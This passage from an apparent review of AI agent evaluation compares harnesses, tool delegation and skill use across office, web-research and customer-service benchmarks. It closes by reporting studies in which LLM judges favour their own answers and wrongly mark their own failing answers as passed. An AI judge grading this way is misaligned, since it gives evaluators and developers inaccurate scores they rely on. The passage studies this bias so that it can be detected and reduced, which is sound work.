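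Comparing the skill and helper experiments suggests that taking away a lead agent's tools has a stronger effect than forgetting. In the helper experiments, the lead agent had no tools of its own and had to delegate everything. Codex with GPT-5 passed 8.8% of 148 office tasks this way, compared with 18.9% of 148 in the skill experiments, where it could act directly. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 passed 10.6% with helpers and 30.2% without. The experiments also differ in other ways, such as where the agent finds its procedures. Still, both systems passed less than half as many tasks when they had to delegate, so a developer should have a good reason for taking away a lead agent's tools.

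Skill use, by contrast, seems to depend on the model rather than the harness. Systems with GPT-5, including Codex, opened almost none of the skills available to them, while Codex with GPT-5.5 opened 82%.

Developers can guard against losses by keeping a set of solved tasks and rerunning it after each addition. They should run each task several times before and after, or ordinary variation between runs will look like forgetting.

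### Evidence from the web and customer service

Most of this evidence comes from coding and science tasks, where an agent runs commands in a sandbox and a script checks the result. Agents can run out of turns or return the wrong format on any task, so these errors probably also occur on the web and with private files, though probably not in exactly the same proportions. For instance, a coding agent can rerun its tests before it stops, while a web agent may have only a confirmation page to show whether it succeeded.

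There is less direct evidence from web tasks. As Guo and colleagues point out, most published results on WebArena, a benchmark of copied websites, describe complete systems that differ in many ways. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) set out to compare harnesses under controlled conditions, and *Mingbird* (2026) reports that its scores for a single model differed by up to 28 points. That is a large effect, but a difference in total scores doesn't show which errors are characteristic of a particular harness.

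*An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine harnesses with GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3. On DeepSearchQA, a web research benchmark, all nine scored between 56% and 58% with Sol. With GLM, four scored between 33% and 39% and the other five between 6% and 13%. Those five did about as well as the others with Sol, so the problem lies in how they work with GLM. A developer who tested only GLM might mistake it for a general weakness at web research.

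Customer service gives the opposite result. CrewAI, one of the nine harnesses, came last with both models on all three versions of TAU-bench. With Sol, it scored between 35% and 39%, while the next-worst harness scored at least 56%. It came second on web research with the same model. This is among the strongest evidence for a design bias in the available results, because the weakness appears with both models and is concentrated in one kind of work. However, the three versions are closely related, and the scores don't show what CrewAI gets wrong.

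No comparable experiment covers long-term memory. Wiedmann and colleagues left memory out of their settings. Some tests in *EvoHarnessBench* carry experience from one stage to the next, but that experience concerns earlier tasks, not facts about a user.

### When the preference belongs to the judge

A grader's bias can be mistaken for a bias in the agent's design. If an LLM judge gives higher scores to long, well-organised reports, a product that writes them will seem to specialise in study tasks. Evaluators can test for this by regrading the same runs with a different judge or with people. If the product's advantage disappears, it came from the benchmark's grading.

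LLM judges often favour their own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) examined rubrics whose items a program can check, such as whether a text obeys a length limit. When an answer failed an item, some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly mark the item as passed if the answer was their own. On medical conversations with more subjective rubrics, the preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Using several judges reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

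Researchers disagree about where this preference comes from. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge selections from a shared list of story requirements, so that writing style couldn't reveal who had made them. The judges showed no preference for their own selections when they didn't know who had made them, but they did when a selection was labeled as their own, even falsely.

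*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that, for ordinary text, hiding which model wrote each answer hardly reduces a judge model's bias toward its own answers. Eight models ranked answers to medical questions, and each ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing the models' names slightly reduced this bias, by about 8%. A judge may favor its own style or repeat its own mistakes when judging, and it can do either without knowing which model wrote the answer.

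All three studies concern written output, not bookings or edited files. Style doesn't affect a state check that looks for a Friday reservation, so the risk is greatest for reports, messages and summaries of what an agent did. *AgentIF-OneDay* relies on such judgements and uses Gemini 3 Pro to make them. Gemini's judgements matched people's on 80% of 171 criteria, compared with 64% for GPT-5.1, so the choice of judge could well alter a ranking in which the leaders are two points apart. The products' models are undisclosed, so readers can't tell whether Gemini was judging its own output.
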